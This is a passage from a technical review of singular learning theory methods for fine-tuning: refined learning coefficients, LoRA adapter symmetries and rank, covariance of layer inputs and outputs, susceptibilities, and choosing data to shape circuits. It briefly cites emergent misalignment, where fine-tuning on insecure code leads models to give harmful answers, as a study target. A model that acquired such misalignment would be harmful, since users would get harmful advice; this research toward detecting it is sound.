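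If the reference were the checkpoint itself, this loss would be zero at the checkpoint and could not be lower anywhere else, so the slope there would be zero and λ̂ could not be negative. The estimate would describe how many directions in weight space change the model's outputs on those prompts, whether the outputs are good or bad. But each checkpoint would have its own target, so the loss function would differ between checkpoints.

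### The refined LLC

Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC to measure part of a network, or a network's relation to part of the data. The weight-refined version lets only a chosen set of weights V move and freezes all the others. The data-refined version takes the loss on a chosen data distribution q′, which may differ from the training distribution. A researcher can also combine them:

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ] as t → 0

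Here vol(t) is the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within t of the checkpoint's loss. The formula gives the same kind of volume exponent as the ordinary LLC, but for V and q′ only. The definition assumes that no nearby setting of V has a lower loss on q′ than the checkpoint, so the slope problem applies separately to each choice of weights and data. To estimate this exponent, the sampler updates only the weights in V and draws minibatches from q′.

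Wang and colleagues studied an attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, trained from scratch on general text for 50,000 steps. They estimated the refined LLC of every head throughout training, with nβ = 30, γ = 200 and four chains of 200 draws. Separately, they classified the heads by replacing each head's output with its average and checking which predictions worsened most. Some heads attend to the previous token or the current one, and two are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The rest memorise common combinations of tokens, which they call multigrams.

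The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, ended with lower estimates, and heads that had memorised more multigrams ended with higher ones. This is some evidence that the estimate tracks complexity in the everyday sense, at least within one layer of one small model.

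The two induction heads had almost the same final value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. Removing that head hurt predictions most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. Wang and colleagues also computed the estimates using a one-layer transformer's predictions as the data, to isolate the simple multigrams that such a model can learn. These estimates suggested that some first-layer heads stopped handling simple multigrams midway through training and began to support second-layer heads on harder ones, such as nested brackets. Separate interventions on the connection between the layers supported this account.

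Three further training runs produced similar curves for the individual heads, and the estimates for the multigram heads fell in every run. But in some of the further runs, the whole-model estimate lacked a period of decline seen in the original run. A whole-model estimate can therefore fail to show a change that appears in the estimates for individual heads.

At the final checkpoint, the refined LLC ranked the heads in nearly the same order as a test that needs much less compute. That test replaces a head's output with its output on a different input and measures how much worse the model performs. The refined LLC therefore added less at a single checkpoint than over a series of them, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. Ji and colleagues point out that researchers can run such measurements automatically on every component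 and checkpoint, but that the results do not identify which computation a change reflects.

### Why restriction may help with fine-tuning

Suppose that fine-tuning changes mainly one attention head and raises its contribution from 5 to 7. If the whole-model estimate is about 100 and varies by 4 between repetitions, the change is too small to distinguish from that variation. An estimate for that head alone could detect it. Estimating one head would also disturb the model less, because at nβ = 30 an estimate of 5 corresponds to a rise in loss of only 0.17 per token, compared with 3.3 for an estimate of 100. Restricting the data helps in a similar way. If the model behaves differently only on medical questions, an average over general text dilutes the difference.

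This argument is derived from a method tested on a model trained from scratch, and it has several pitfalls. Refined estimates for separate components need not sum to the estimate for the whole. With the loss (u + v)², for example, each weight has λ = 1/2 when the other is frozen, but the pair together also has λ = 1/2, not 1. A head's refined LLC can also change when its own weights have not, because fine-tuning has changed the rest of the network. Since a network has many components, some will show a large change by chance, so a researcher who picks the component with the largest change should test whether it recurs in a new fine-tuning run. If the developer trained an adapter, the obvious choice for V is the adapter's weights, but the result then depends on the adapter's coordinates, which are the subject of the next section.

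### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

The studies above suggest most of the following steps. The last step and the noise-free check in step 5 follow from problems specific to fine-tuning.

1. Choose the data and the loss before seeing any results, and use the same examples for every checkpoint. Compute the checkpoint's own loss on the full set of examples, because at nβ = 30 an error of 0.01 in it shifts λ̂ by 0.3.

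2. Tune the sampler on the base weights, an intermediate checkpoint and the final weights, then freeze the settings. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier on. Small adjustments matter as well: Wang and colleagues saw a period of decline move from steps 6,500–8,500 to steps 5,500–8,000 on some datasets, and thought that raising nβ from 23 to 30 was the likelier cause.

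3. Run several chains per checkpoint, and give every checkpoint the same sequence of minibatches and random noise. Hoogland and colleagues did this and found that it smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape. Then repeat the whole procedure with different noise, since a shared sequence can conceal sampling error. In one of their models, single chains varied widely but repeated multi-chain estimates agreed much better, so the spread between repeated estimates is the fairer yardstick for a claimed change.

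4. Show the loss traces, meaning the recorded loss at each sampler step. A trace should rise and then become flat. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. A trace that sinks below its starting value points to a slope or an escape. In their image-classifier experiments they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and these were too rare to affect the curves. In a fine-tuning run, negative estimates would gather at one end, so removing them would remove part of the trend.

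5. Report the size of the gradient on the evaluation data at each checkpoint. The gradient alone does not determine the distortion, however. In the one-dimensional example, a slope of 2 costs 12 in a flat direction, 4.5 when h = 10 and only 0.06 when h = 1,000. A more direct check is to run the sampler without its noise and multiply the resulting drop in loss by nβ. In the example, the weight settles at u = −0.1, where the loss is 0.15 lower, and 30 × 0.15 gives exactly the deduction of 4.5. In a real network this separation would only be approximate.

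6. Repeat the fine-tuning itself with several random seeds. More sampler chains cannot reveal how much one training run differs from another. Lau and colleagues used five seeds for each setting and plotted 95% confidence intervals.

7. Train a control from the same base weights on more pretraining data, with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Learning rate and batch size affected the estimates in Lau and colleagues' image classifiers, and restarting training may shift λ̂ whatever the data. Only a difference between the two runs is evidence about the fine-tuning data. The control's weights may move less, so it helps to report how far each run travelled from the base. For a question about one trait, a second control on matched data without it, such as secure code for a study of insecure code, is more specific.

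The full protocol takes a lot of compute. Each estimate takes 3.5 hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. At that rate, it would take about 91 hours to measure the base weights and two later checkpoints from each of three fine-tuning runs and three control runs on two datasets, without repeating any estimates with new noise. If compute is limited, a few checkpoints with controls are more useful than a dense curve from a single run.

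## How do low-rank adapters change the learning coefficient?

In an adapted matrix W = W_pre + BA, the frozen matrix W_pre is m by d, B is m by r, and A is r by d. The network uses only the product BA, and many pairs of factors have the same product, so an adapter has some degeneracy whatever the task. The product also has rank at most r, so the update depends on at most r directions of the layer's input and affects at most r directions of its output. An estimate that samples the adapter's weights reflects this degeneracy and the rank limit as well as the data.

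### One update, many pairs of factors

Replacing A with gA and B with Bg⁻¹, where g is any invertible r by r matrix, leaves the product BA unchanged because g⁻¹ and g cancel. Ferry and colleagues call this replacement the gauge action. The simplest case is doubling one factor and halving the other. Since g has r² entries, a rank-8 adapter that uses its full rank has 64 independent directions along which the loss is exactly constant.

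The theoretical LLC does not depend on which of these pairs training reached. Lau and colleagues proved that it stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, and the gauge action is such a change. The sampler's distance penalty can change under the gauge action, because ordinary distance in the entries of A and B changes when A grows and B shrinks.

In the smallest possible adapter, A and B are single numbers a and b. Suppose the loss is (ba − 1)²/2. Every pair with ba = 1 is then a minimum with λ = 1/2, where the loss is flat in one direction and has curvature a² + b² in the other. The curvature is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. With the Pythia settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), λ̂ is 0.08 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second, although the two adapters compute the same function. Wang and colleagues have reason to believe that their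 refined estimates put attention heads in the right order even where the values are wrong. With adapters, a difference in how the product is split between A and B could be enough to reverse the order.

A weaker penalty distorts the estimate less. With the settings that Hitchcock and Hoogland used for deep linear networks (nβ of about 72,000 and γ = 1), the estimate is 0.50 for both splits. RMSProp scaling doesn't help, because it changes how fast the sampler explores the local posterior but not the posterior itself, which includes the penalty.

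*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) notes that developers usually initialise the factors so that BA = 0 and fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model. They commonly do this by setting A to random values and B to zero. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so the loss has no curvature along A. The loss gains curvature along A as B grows.

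An adapter update that only gets larger can look like one that gets more complex, because λ̂ can rise substantially while the theoretical λ stays the same. For example, suppose a 768 by 768 matrix has a rank-1 adapter BA, and γ/nβ is a tenth of the curvature of the loss with respect to the entries of BA. A stays at length 1, while B grows from length 0.1 to 1 without changing direction. If each checkpoint is a minimum and only curvature counts, λ̂ rises from 384 to 698, while the theoretical λ is 767.5 throughout.

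Rebalancing the factors before sampling removes the estimate's dependence on how scale is split between B and A. If the product has singular value decomposition BA = UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ, then setting B = UΣ^½ and A = Σ^½Vᵀ divides the scale evenly. For an update of full rank r, any other balanced pair differs from this one only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves distance. The estimate still depends on the update's overall size.

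The same symmetry affects other methods that work with A and B separately. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proposes an optimiser whose steps do not depend on how the update is split between A and B, because its projections are the same for every equivalent pair of full-rank factors. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) deliberately breaks the symmetry by giving each rank component (a column of B and the matching row of A) its own noise level, which singles out particular components and helps to decide which ones to prune. The penalty used in LLC estimation also breaks the symmetry, as a side effect.

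### How the rank of the update enters λ

If every change to BA affects the output, an adapter on one layer has the same learning coefficient as reduced-rank regression, the classical problem of fitting a linear map of limited rank. Aoyagi and Watanabe solved that problem in 2005. Write ρ for the rank of the true update, meaning the one that generated the data. Ferry and colleagues quote the result, which in slightly rearranged form is

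λ = ½ · min over s of [ ρ(m + d − ρ) + s(m − ρ) + (d − ρ − s)(r − ρ − s) ]

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to min(d, r) − ρ. The term ρ(m + d − ρ) is the number of independent ways to change a matrix of rank ρ without changing its rank. The other two terms come from the r − ρ components that the true update does not need. To switch off such a component, it is enough for either its column of B or its row of A to be zero. The number s counts the components switched off through B, and the minimum picks the division that constrains the weights least.

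For a 768 by 768 matrix, a common size in small transformers, the formula gives these values:

| Adapter rank r | Rank ρ of the true update | λ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 384 | 768 |
| 1 | 1 | 767.5 | 768 |
| 8 | 0 | 3,064 | 6,144 |
| 8 | 1 | 3,446 | 6,144 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,590 | 6,144 |
| 8 | 8 | 6,112 | 6,144 |

An adapter that uses its full rank is almost a regular model. Its λ is only r²/2 below half the parameter count, a reduction of 1/2 for each direction of the gauge action. Unused rank lowers λ far more, roughly halving it when none of the rank is used (ρ = 0).

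If a rank-1 adapter and a rank-8 adapter learn the same rank-1 update, they compute the same function, but their learning coefficients are 767.5 and 3,446. Estimates from adapters of different rank are therefore not comparable, even if the adapters have learned the same thing. Rank-1 adapters matter in practice because they can be enough to produce emergent misalignment.

With r = 8, increasing the true rank from 1 to 2 raises λ from 3,446 to 3,827.5, however small the second component is. A component of size one millionth would hardly change any output, so a new behaviour could not explain the rise. A sampler at a realistic temperature would not be noticeably affected by such a component. After ordinary training, BA almost always has full rank r when its tiniest components are counted, so in practice λ̂ depends on how many components are large enough to affect the sampler at the chosen temperature.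 Plotting the singular values of BA beside λ̂ would show whether a rise in the estimate coincides with a component growing past that size.

The formula gives the smallest λ among all pairs (A, B) that produce the true update, but an adapter's usual starting point has a larger λ. At that point, all eight columns of B are zero and A has rank 8, which puts 8 × 768 = 6,144 constraints on the weights and gives a local λ of 3,072. Zeroing four columns of B and the rows of A for the other four components instead requires 16 fewer constraints, which gives 3,064. Both pairs represent the zero update, but no gauge transformation connects them because gauge transformations preserve the rank of A. Two checkpoints that compute the same function can therefore have different LLCs.

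If a run starts with a zero update and ends with all eight components in use, the learning coefficient would rise from 3,072 to 6,112, provided that both checkpoints are minima for their own data and the formula applies. The adapter's structure produces this near-doubling whatever the task, so a rise in λ̂ during adapter training is weak evidence that the task itself added complexity.

### Which updates change the output

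The formula assumes that every change to BA affects the network's output on some input. Whether it does depends on the frozen network around the adapter and on the data. Ferry and colleagues analyse this with a linear approximation for a single-output network. For a given input, let p be the vector of activations entering the adapted layer and q the sensitivity of the network's output to each component of the layer's output. To first order, an update ΔW changes the network's output by qᵀΔWp.

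If S = BA − B₀A₀ is the difference between the adapter's update and the true one, the average rise in loss is

K = ½ · E[(qᵀSp)²] = ½ · vec(S)ᵀ C vec(S)

where vec(S) lists the entries of S in one long vector. The matrix C is the forward-backward covariance. Its entries are averages of products of the form (qᵢpⱼ)(qₖpₗ), so it combines what enters the layer with what happens to the layer's output afterwards. It depends only on the pretrained network and the inputs, and a researcher can in principle compute it before training any adapter.

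If all the eigenvalues of C are positive, every change to the weight matrix is visible in the output and the reduced-rank formula applies. If some are zero, some changes are invisible, but they affect λ only if an adapter can make them. Since the difference S has rank at most r + ρ, the formula still applies as long as no nonzero matrix of rank r + ρ or less is invisible. For a rank-8 adapter with a rank-8 true update, the formula applies if every nonzero invisible matrix has rank 17 or more.

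The condition fails in two common situations. The first is when one of the layer's input units is zero on all the data, because an update that changes only the weights on that unit has rank 1 and no effect. The second is when the dataset is small. With a single output, each example gives one linear equation that an invisible update must satisfy. If we fix the column vector of a rank-1 update to a 768 by 768 matrix, its row vector still has 768 free entries, so with fewer than 768 examples, some nonzero rank-1 update is invisible on all of them.

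When the condition fails, λ tends to fall. At a given solution, let κ be the number of independent first-order changes an adapter could make to BA without affecting the output. Ferry and colleagues prove that λ is at least κ/4 below the formula's value when A, B and BA have equal rank at the solution. The coefficient λ cannot be lower than half the number of independent first-order changes that do affect the output.

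They illustrate this with a rank-1 adapter on a 2 by 2 matrix. The adapter has A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂)ᵀ, and the true update has a 1 in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. The errors in the four entries are then

- upper left: u = a₁b₁ − 1
- upper right: b₁a₂
- lower left: b₂a₁
- lower right: b₂a₂

Near the solution a₁ = b₁ = 1, these errors combine differently depending on which entries affect the output:

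| Entries that affect the output | Loss, up to constant factors | κ | λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | u² + a₂² + b₂² | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| All except the upper right | u² + b₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the upper left and lower right | u² + a₂²b₂² | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With all four entries visible, the data determine u, a₂ and b₂, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. Hiding the upper right entry leaves a₂ free, so its 1/2 disappears. If the lower left entry is hidden as well, the only remaining constraint on a₂ and b₂ is that their product is zero. The solutions for a₂ and b₂ then form two crossing lines, as they do for the loss a²b². Together the lines contribute 1/2, so λ is still 1, but they also add a logarithmic factor that makes the volume of low-loss weights larger.

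The diagonal pattern arises if some inputs activate only the layer's first input unit and affect the output only through the layer's first output unit, while the other inputs use only the second pair of units. The weights connecting one pair to the other then have no effect on the output for any input in the data.

### Why the most degenerate solution may be a different update

Some weight changes don't affect the fit to the data, so several different updates can fit equally well. If a Bayesian learner can consider all of these updates, its posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest learning coefficient λ, even if that isn't the true update. If several updates tie for the smallest λ, the posterior concentrates on the one with the largest multiplicity.

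Ferry and colleagues construct a 3 by 3 example with r = 2. The true update is diagonal with entries 1, 0 and 0, so its rank is 1. One of the invisible matrices has equal entries in the first two diagonal positions, which makes the diagonal update with entries ½, −½ and 0 indistinguishable from the true one. The updates that fit the data form three planes that meet at this false, rank-2 update. λ is 3 at both updates, but the multiplicity is 3 at the false update and 2 at the true one. The posterior therefore comes to favour the false update by a factor that grows like log n.

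The reduced-rank formula would give λ = 3.5 in this example. The actual λ is lower, even though κ = 0 at the true update, because the invisible matrices also interact with the adapter's spare component, which enters only at second order. Checking first-order changes is therefore not enough to show that the formula applies.

A localised sampler estimates the value at the checkpoint, so its result can differ from the global coefficient without any sampling error.

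### What the experiments found

Ferry and colleagues tested how far this theory describes actual networks in three increasingly realistic experiments. The estimates reported here come from a Langevin sampler that accepts or rejects each step to correct the error from finite step sizes, which is computationally feasible for small or linearised models. They used localised priors to keep the sampler near the fitted adapter, and compared estimators that use one or several temperatures. For reference, they also calculated the value predicted from the curvature at the fitted point alone.

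The synthetic experiment used a frozen network with random weights, eight inputs, four hidden layers of 12 ReLU units and one output. It computed the activations and sensitivities at each hidden layer for 2,000 random inputs, then generated responses from the linear approximation with a random true update and unit noise. This made the linearisation exact by construction, so the formula could fail only because of the covariance.

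With r = ρ = 2, the formula gives 18 for the first hidden layer and 22 for the other three. The estimates were lower, increasingly so with depth, but agreed with the prediction from curvature in every layer. With r = 8 and ρ = 1, the formula gives 33 for the first layer and 44 for the rest. The estimates were again lower than the formula's values, but far above the prediction from curvature. At the true update, the seven spare components affect the loss only through products of small numbers, which do not contribute to the curvature. A method that counts only directions with nonzero curvature would therefore miss much of the complexity of an adapter with more rank than it needs.

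For the second experiment, they trained two networks on upright 8 by 8 images of handwritten digits and adapted them to images rotated by 25 degrees. The adaptation set had 500 images, 50 per digit, and both networks predicted the digit as a number on a continuous scale. One network had four hidden layers of 24 ReLU units, and the other was a two-block transformer that read the eight rows of pixels as tokens. They put a rank-8 adapter into one module at a time and froze everything else.

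All the estimates were far below the formula's value for an update of rank 8, which is 320 for the first layer of the ReLU network and 160 for each of the other three. The ReLU network's estimates fell from the first layer to the fourth, whose covariance had the most zero eigenvalues. A shortage of data cannot fully explain the gap, because a value of 160 needs only 320 independent constraints and there were 500 images. Most estimates agreed with the prediction from curvature, but those for the first ReLU layer and the first transformer block did not.

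This experiment also tested the linear approximation. Early in training, the approximation's error was small compared with the change in the network's output. The error grew steadily, at a rate that depended on the layer, until it was about as large as the change itself. Ferry and colleagues conclude that the theory describes the geometry around the pretrained model better than it describes a whole fine-tuning run.

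The last experiment used RoBERTa base, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768. It is an encoder, which fills in masked words, and not a model that generates text. The task was to judge how similar two sentences are, with 512 training pairs from a standard benchmark. The prompt joined the two sentences with a masked word, and the output was the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" in that position. They linearised the model at its pretrained weights and fitted a rank-8 adapter to one query or value projection at a time. (These are two of the matrices inside an attention layer.)

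Every estimate was below 256, whereas the formula gives 6,112. Much of this gap comes from the size of the dataset. A value of 6,112 needs 12,224 independent constraints, and 512 pairs with one output each can supply at most 512 at first order, so the comparison does not show that the pretrained network itself makes most updates invisible. The differences between layers are more informative, because every layer had the same data. Both the estimates and the eigenvalues of the covariance depended strongly on the layer. The eigenvalues, which Ferry and colleagues computed from 4,096 examples, fell off more slowly in earlier layers. For the value projections, the eigenvalues followed the order of the layers, but for the query projections of layers 4 to 12 they were nearly the same.

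Two adapters with the same rank and parameter count can have very different learning coefficients because of where they are in the network. A higher λ̂ in an early layer doesn't show that the adapter there learned something more complicated. Ferry and colleagues suggest that the covariance might help developers choose which layers to adapt, but they have not tested this.

The theory and experiments differ from ordinary language-model fine-tuning. The theory assumes one output, an exact linear approximation and data that some adapter of the chosen rank could have generated. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, and each additional output can only make more updates visible, so its learning coefficients may be closer to the formula. Developers also usually adapt many matrices at once, but the theory treats one layer at a time and does not cover interactions between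 adapters in different layers.

### Sampling the factors, the merged matrix or the whole network

A researcher can sample an adapted model in at least three ways. The refined LLC of Wang and colleagues allows any chosen set of weights to move, so that set could be the factors A and B. After adding BA to the frozen matrix, it could instead be the merged matrix W, or every weight in the network. For a single 768 by 768 layer and a rank-8 adapter that uses its full rank, they compare as follows:

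| Weights that move | How many | λ if every change is visible | Depends on the split between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12,288 | 6,112 | In theory no, in estimates yes |
| Merged matrix W | 589,824 | 294,912 | No |
| All weights, after merging | the whole network | no known formula | No |

Sampling A and B measures how tightly the data constrain the adapter, given the frozen network. It suits comparisons between checkpoints of one adapter run, where r and the adapted layers stay fixed. It misses any change to the matrix that the adapter can't make, and its results can't be compared directly with those for a model whose developer trained the full matrix.

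Sampling the merged matrix allows that comparison, because W has the same form however training produced it. But adapter training may not end at a minimum of the loss with respect to W. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradients for A and B are BᵀG and GAᵀ. Both can be zero after training while G remains large. With r = 8, G can still have nonzero entries in a 760 by 760 block once the axes are aligned with the adapter. Moving away from the merged matrix can then reduce the loss, which lowers λ̂ and can make it negative.

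The merged matrix also needs a larger nβ, because at nβ = 30 an estimate of only 1,000 would mean that the loss rises by 33 per token.

The two measurements can show different trends. In the linearised 2 by 2 example, the merged matrix has λ = 2 with all four entries visible, 3/2 with one hidden and 1 with two hidden. The corresponding values for the adapter are 3/2, 1 and 1. Hiding a second entry therefore lowers λ for the merged matrix but not for the adapter.

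Sampling all weights is the natural choice for a claim about the complexity of the whole model. It includes directions in which a change in one layer compensates for a change in another, which are excluded when the other layers are held fixed. However, the weights frozen during fine-tuning vastly outnumber the adapter's, so their contribution to the estimate can hide a change in the adapter. The loss also slopes along directions in these frozen weights, because the developer never trained them on the fine-tuning data.

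Training more weights can lower λ. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) analyses a network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs that learns to output zero from noisy data. If the input weights are random and frozen, only the million output weights are trainable and λ is 500,000. Making all two million weights trainable reduces λ to at most 13,737, because the input weights can then shrink towards zero, where the output weights have little effect on the network's output.

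That comparison is between global coefficients. At a typical random setting of the input weights, with all the output weights at zero, the local λ is 500,000 whether the input weights are frozen or free to vary. A localised sampler started there would not reach the more degenerate solutions. The difference between restricted and whole-model estimates therefore depends on the checkpoint as well as the number of weights, so no fixed correction converts one into the other.

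## What can susceptibilities show about a fine-tuning run?

If an LLC estimate changes during fine-tuning, susceptibilities can help show which part of the data is related to the change. They can be estimated from the sampler's random movements around a checkpoint, without retraining.

### From a data shift to a covariance

Let L(w) be the loss on the current data and L′(w) the loss on another dataset, such as computer code. If a fraction h of the data comes from the other dataset, the loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The local posterior is then proportional to

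exp( −nβ · (L(w) + hΔL(w)) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, which physicists would call an observable. If p₀ is the local posterior at h = 0, the average of φ after the shift is

⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ · e^(−nβhΔL) · p₀ dw / ∫ e^(−nβhΔL) · p₀ dw

At h = 0, differentiating the numerator gives −nβ⟨φΔL⟩, and differentiating the denominator adds nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. The rate of change is therefore

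d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ · (⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL)

This is a version of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics, which uses the random fluctuations of an undisturbed system to predict how it would respond to a small disturbance. *Structural Inference* and the later papers divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Suppose a sampler returns four draws:

| Draw | φ | ΔL | Product of deviations from the averages |
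|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.00175 |

The covariance is 0.00175, so χ = −0.00175. At nβ = 30, the response is −30 × 0.00175 = −0.0525. Replacing 1% of the data would lower the average of φ by about 0.0005.

Real estimates need far more draws. When φ and ΔL are weakly related, the error in their estimated correlation is about 1/√N for N independent draws, or 0.05 for 400 draws. SGLD draws are not independent, so the error is larger. *Structural Inference* names sampling quality as the method's main limitation and adds that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

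### Measuring one component

To study one component, such as an attention head, researchers let φ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights change. Multiplying the average of φ by nβ gives the component's refined LLC. *Structural Inference* therefore describes the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of that LLC.

A nonzero susceptibility does not imply that the learning coefficient would change. Suppose the loss along one direction is a parabola, and the new data would make it twice as steep. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on either dataset. But the steeper loss would keep the weights closer to the minimum, which reduces the average rise in the original loss. Without a distance penalty, the susceptibility at nβ = 30 is −0.00056.

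The estimator uses two chains. One varies only the component's weights and gives the averages of φ and φΔL. The other varies every weight and gives the average of ΔL, because a data shift affects the posterior over the whole network. Elliott and Murfet point out that the result still lacks a constant factor, which differs between components. Researchers correct for this by standardising each component's values, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes the pattern across data comparable between components, but not the overall size. Sizes are not directly comparable between datasets either, since a dataset that differs more from the training text tends to produce larger values.

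The smallest shift gives extra weight to a single token y after a context x. If ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

Averaging these values over all the tokens in a dataset gives the susceptibility to that dataset. A researcher can therefore reuse one set of draws for any dataset, including a fine-tuning set. If the fine-tuning loss covers only the response tokens, the average should too. *Structural Inference* checked this relationship using mixtures with 10% new data, for which the per-token averages should be ten times the mixture susceptibilities. The fitted slope was 9.8 and the correlation was 0.96.

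Once a component's average susceptibility is subtracted, a negative value means changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. The component then appears to help predict the token, which the papers call expression. A positive value suggests that the component works against predicting the token, which they call suppression.

### Reading the table of components and tokens

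The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row per token and one column per component. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions of variation in this matrix. Each direction pairs a weighted list of tokens with a weighted list of components that respond to them in a coordinated way.

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the principle with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They removed a line of spins to form a wall between two regions, leaving both open to a third. Using 20,000 samples, they measured the covariance between each of six selected spins and the total of the spins in each region, which was enough to recover the layout. Each spin's covariance with its own region was about 25 to 41, while spins beside the wall had a covariance of 0 to 1 with the region on the other side.

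*Structural Inference* applied the method to the attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters that Wang and colleagues had used for the refined LLC. The data consisted of 20,000 tokens from each source, such as code, patents and legal opinions. The sampler used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with four chains of 100 draws each.

The first direction accounted for 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. All heads responded similarly, and the direction mainly separated the ends of words from word starts and spaces. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model has learned where words begin and end. The estimator may contribute to the uniformity, because every head's calculation uses the same baseline for a given token, taken from the second chain, and multiplies it by that head's average rise in loss.

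The second direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs. Its token weights contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. A third direction partly matched heads that earlier work had linked to closing brackets. In the four comparisons shown, the susceptibilities had a negligible correlation with the damage caused by removing a head, so they were not simply a substitute for that measurement.

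A specific circuit can account for a tiny share of the variance. If fine-tuning changes a similarly specific circuit, a summary of the highest-variance directions could easily omit it.

### Following susceptibilities through training

*Embryology of a Language Model* repeated the analysis at checkpoints of the same model during pretraining. It mapped the tokens with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep neighbouring points together. It also averaged the susceptibilities over types of token, so its conclusions did not depend on the maps alone.

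For repeated sequences, the averages were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they rose quickly. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second direction's share of the variance among these tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%. Other measures show the induction circuit forming in the same period.

The researchers also found, without looking for it, that spaces following other spaces were separated from the rest of the tokens on the maps, and that their position depended on how many spaces came before. They suggest that the model developed a way of counting spaces, but cannot explain how it works. They warn that it may depend on the model's 5,000-token vocabulary, which often treats a space as a separate token. The maps had a similar broad organisation in all four training runs.

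This design is useful for fine-tuning because it keeps the tokens fixed and follows their susceptibilities from one checkpoint to the next. A study of emergent misalignment could do the same with a fixed set of insecure code, ordinary code and harmful answers. However, standardising each checkpoint separately would hide a change that scaled all of a component's values equally. The unstandardised values couldn't confirm such a change either, because the missing constant can also change between checkpoints.

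### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

The main directions of a matrix give only a coarse picture. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities across the attention heads of Pythia-14M. They used 780,000 context-token pairs, 60,000 from each of 13 sources. After removing the response common to all heads, they linked each pair to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones.

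The researchers found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication is in a different cluster from one used for formatting. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as the letters h, u and y used as variables after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the pairs in most of 30 randomly sampled clusters.

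As an independent check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues caution that the match rate doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence between clusters and features.

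The Pythia-14M clusters also remained more tightly linked than random groups when the susceptibilities came from models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models' own susceptibilities gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the lower count may come from poorer sampling or less reliable distances in higher dimensions.

In the theory behind the clusters, Gordon and colleagues describe each token's susceptibility as a sum of the model's responses to different patterns in the data, weighted by how strongly each pattern explains the token. They expect the response to a pattern to be close to zero until the model has developed some structure for it. Susceptibilities at the pretrained checkpoint may therefore show which existing components a fine-tuning set would engage, but they are unlikely to reveal structure that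 has not yet formed.

The patterns in these clusters are also mostly local, such as punctuation, grammar and code syntax. A tendency to give harmful advice is a property of whole responses and may not be visible in any single token.

### Choosing data to change the model

If the matrix χ predicts the internal change dμ that follows from a data change dh, a researcher can also start from the desired change and work backwards:

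dμ = χ · dh, so dh = χ⁺ · dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest of the data changes that come closest to the target. The constant nβ is left out. *Patterning*, published in January 2026, introduced this approach and tested it in two experiments.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. The researchers used the second direction of the matrix to find tokens that engage the circuit, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training. They trained four new models for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on a standard test of induction. The unmodified runs usually produced one induction head, sometimes two, while runs with a weight of 4 often produced three.

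This shows that the chosen tokens matter for the circuit. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find these tokens, because a simple search for repeated sequences would probably select many of them.

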